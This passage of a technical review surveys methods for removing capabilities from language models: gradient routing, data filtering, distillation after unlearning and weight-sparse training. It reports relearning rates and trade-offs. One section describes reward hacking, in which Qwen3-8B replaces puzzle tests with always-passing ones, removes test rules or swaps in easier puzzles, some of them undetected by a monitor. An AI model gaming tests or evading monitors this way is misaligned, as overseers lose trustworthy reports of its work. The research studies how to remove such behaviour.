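They first trained models with 8 to 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted skill. Whenever some Spanish was unlabeled, SGTM removed more of it than filtering or the original routing method did, but it left the models worse at English than filtering did. To measure how much Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network, they compared each model with ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish. In one run of the largest model, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabeled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000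 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7 percent. Leakage fell as models grew, which is encouraging, but even the largest model was tiny by current standards.

The evidence that absorption causes this is less complete. In a model trained with perfect labels, Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the designated weights than English text did, even with no masking. But in the other weights, the two languages produced gradients of similar size. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients, which they did not measure, also matters.

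They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which left out biology articles, and a strict one, which also left out medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table expresses each model's loss as a percentage reduction in effective training compute. A figure of 99 percent means an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 1 percent of the compute, and a negative figure means the model did better than an ordinary one.

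| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth science | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge but reduced knowledge of neighboring subjects considerably more than the weak filter did. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because biology articles help a model learn medicine. The filtered models gained general knowledge because their training used the same compute on fewer subjects.

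The SGTM model relearned biology slowly. It took 92 million tokens of biology text to return to the ordinary model's loss, about two thirds of the roughly 137 million in the original training set. The strictly filtered model took the same amount and the weakly filtered one slightly less (85 million), while a model edited with RMU after training took only 13 million. Among models with equal general knowledge, SGTM did about as well as the weak filter, but its loss fell faster at first, so some of the biology was easy to recover.

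Even before the designated part was deleted, the model's biology loss matched that of a model trained with 85 percent less compute, probably because the designated part was too small and isolated to learn the subject well. That is a problem for developers who want to give the full model to trusted users and the reduced one to everyone else. For a less strict version, the equivalent reduction in compute was 30 percent before deletion and 88 percent afterward, so developers can get a more capable full model if they accept a less thorough removal.

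### Routing in larger models

The largest experiments apply routing after the initial training. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used it against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers did not intend. They froze a trained model and added two groups of neurons to every MLP block, one to keep and one to delete. When an automatic monitor flagged an attempt as a hack, only the neurons to be deleted learned from it, while both groups learned from all other attempts. They also trained the model on a separate task with only the neurons to be kept switched on, so that it would work after the deletion.

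In one test, Qwen3-8B had to return solutions to arithmetic puzzles, each with a test that checks the solution. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing one of the test's rules, or by substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the first trick. When the researchers penalized flagged attempts, the model stopped using that trick but removed the rule in about 26 percent of attempts. With routing, the full model used the first trick in up to 38 percent of attempts, and deleting the second group of neurons reduced all cheating to nearly zero. The model's solve rate was still about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Without routing, the same deletion left cheating at about 22 percent.

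The model never adopted any of the undetected tricks during the routed training, so this test doesn't show that routing absorbs them. Better evidence comes from six simpler tasks with a 135-million-parameter model, where detecting some forms of cheating was enough to suppress the others. But in those tasks the researchers also penalized flagged attempts while training the version they would keep, so the penalty may explain some of the suppression.

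They also trained Qwen3-32B to imitate examples of a stronger model's work on programming tasks, including some in which it cheated. After deletion, Qwen3-32B never cheated, even when prompts encouraged it, and it solved as many tasks as a model trained on perfectly filtered examples. Routing can therefore work in a model more than 100 times the size of the Wikipedia model. But removing a behavior the model has just learned is a narrower problem than removing knowledge it learned throughout its original training.

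### Never teaching the capability

To test filtering, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with text about dangerous biology and some without. The strict version of their filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, which removed between 8 and 10 percent of documents. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the suspicious documents in the last tenth of the training text and restored the ones it classified as safe. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training.

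The researchers measured the effect of filtering with WMDP's biology questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on these questions, so they dropped the ones that other models could answer from the options alone and ran a second test in which the model rated each answer separately. On the second test, the filtered models scored at about chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Filtering did not measurably reduce general knowledge or common sense.

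The main advantage of filtering was that it held up under further training. The filtered models largely withstood 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about dangerous biology, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had survived. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not bring the knowledge back in the filtered models. If filtering had merely suppressed the knowledge, unrelated training might have revived it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is still not very much, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect that obtaining good text to train on would be harder.

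Filtering cannot stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about dangerous biology. Adding circuit breaking kept the models from using the passage, but no combination of defenses withstood both retraining and a supplied passage. Filtering also seems less suited to removing tendencies than facts. In earlier work by others, filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise information to know a scientific fact but can learn rudeness from almost anything.

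A filter also discards harmless text. When O'Brien's filter is set to catch 98 percent of hazardous documents, only 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous, according to Shilov, Cloud and colleagues. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) discard less harmless text by filtering individual tokens. They tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving knowledge of biology. The models either saw the medical tokens but were not trained to predict them, or saw a placeholder instead. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens preserved more knowledge of biology than discarding whole documents.

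Token filtering also worked better in larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, an ordinary model could match the filtered one's medical ability with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, it needed about 1/30. This is some evidence against the worry that larger models will learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses. Rathi and Radford also found that even poor classifiers worked well if they were set to remove more text and the model had enough training compute. The drawback is that the classifier then also removes text the model was meant to learn from.

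### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh network

Developers who already have a trained model can still benefit from training a new one from scratch. In distillation, a new "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) used this to separate what a model does from what remains in its weights.

Researchers trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean and another, the teacher, on English alone. They then trained two students to copy the teacher's outputs on both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both matched the teacher's outputs almost exactly. But when the researchers then trained the students on Korean, the one that had started from the bilingual model's weights learned it quickly, while the other was about as slow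 as the teacher. They found the same pattern when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division instead of Korean.

Nobody could have predicted this difference by testing the students' ordinary outputs. It is strong evidence that the old weights still held something useful for Korean that no longer affected what the model did, but fast relearning alone doesn't show that a complete backup pathway survived.

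In practice, no perfect teacher exists, so Lee, Foote and colleagues used models that had gone through ordinary unlearning as teachers. Training fresh networks to match these models' outputs made relearning much slower, in some cases nearly as slow as after perfect filtering. A student can learn only from the teacher's outputs, so a pathway that doesn't affect them isn't copied, even if nobody has located it. But the student also copies the teacher's faults. After unlearning with RMU, the arithmetic model still solved 6.8 percent of the unwanted problems and only 62 percent of the wanted ones, and its student resisted relearning less well than students of better teachers.

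Training a fresh network is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They replaced the unlearned model's weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to discard and β sets the strength of the noise. They then trained the damaged network to copy the unlearned model. A larger α made relearning slower but the repair longer. The amount of noise mattered much less, and simply shrinking the weights could also work. At its strongest setting, the method matched perfect filtering with 60 to 80 percent of the compute, and it needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training text.

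The method worked less well on a real model. On Gemma-2-2B and WMDP, it slowed relearning but lowered the average MMLU score by 4.88 percent, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute the weaker results to the short repair, which used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original training.

### Networks with fewer connections

All of these methods need a target chosen in advance. A more ambitious idea is to train networks whose skills are separate from the start, so that developers could decide later what to remove. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few input and output connections, which discouraged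 the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the task. The circuits were therefore necessary as well as sufficient, and the model had no full backup elsewhere, at least for these tasks.

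The circuits still overlap with the rest of the network. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections, but the task uses only nine. The other 32 may serve different behaviors, so deleting the components could damage those behaviors too. On harder tasks, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several neurons that also had other functions, though less so than in ordinary models.

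They also describe one case of redundancy, in a circuit that counts nested brackets. Two successive attention layers write nearly the same signal to one position in the residual stream. Removing the second layer's signal raised the model's loss by 0.004, but replacing it with a rescaled copy of the first layer's signal raised the loss by only 0.0007. The second layer therefore mostly amplifies the first layer's signal, and it is not a backup, because the model gets worse without it.

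*Weight-sparse transformers* reports that these models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of ordinary models with similar ability, and its researchers don't expect them to reach the frontier. A 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, finds that many of the remaining weights have a role people can understand, far more than in ordinary models. But such a weight can still serve several capabilities, so this is only indirect evidence that a capability could be removed cleanly.

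### Effects on redundancy and entanglement

The methods solve different parts of the problem:

| Method | Redundancy | Entanglement |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing, including SGTM | Gathers most pathways into one part, which developers can delete as a whole | Reduced, but neighboring subjects still suffer |
| Data filtering | Stops pathways from forming, if the filter catches enough text | Not reduced; harmful and harmless text still overlap |
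| Distillation after unlearning | Leaves behind pathways that don't affect the teacher's outputs | Not reduced; the student copies the teacher's side effects |
| Weight-sparse training | No full backups in the tasks tested, but some overlap | Reduced |

These entries are mostly inferences from how the methods work and from what happened after deletion or retraining. None of the main experiments calculated interactions between components. Ward and colleagues came closest, because they ran their model in the four states needed to calculate the interaction between its two groups of added neurons: with both groups, with each group alone and, before training, with neither.

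In the Wikipedia model trained with routing, deleting the designated part removed most of the model's biology knowledge, so the rest of the network contained no full backup. Components inside the designated part may still back each other up, but developers don't need to know which ones if they delete the whole part.
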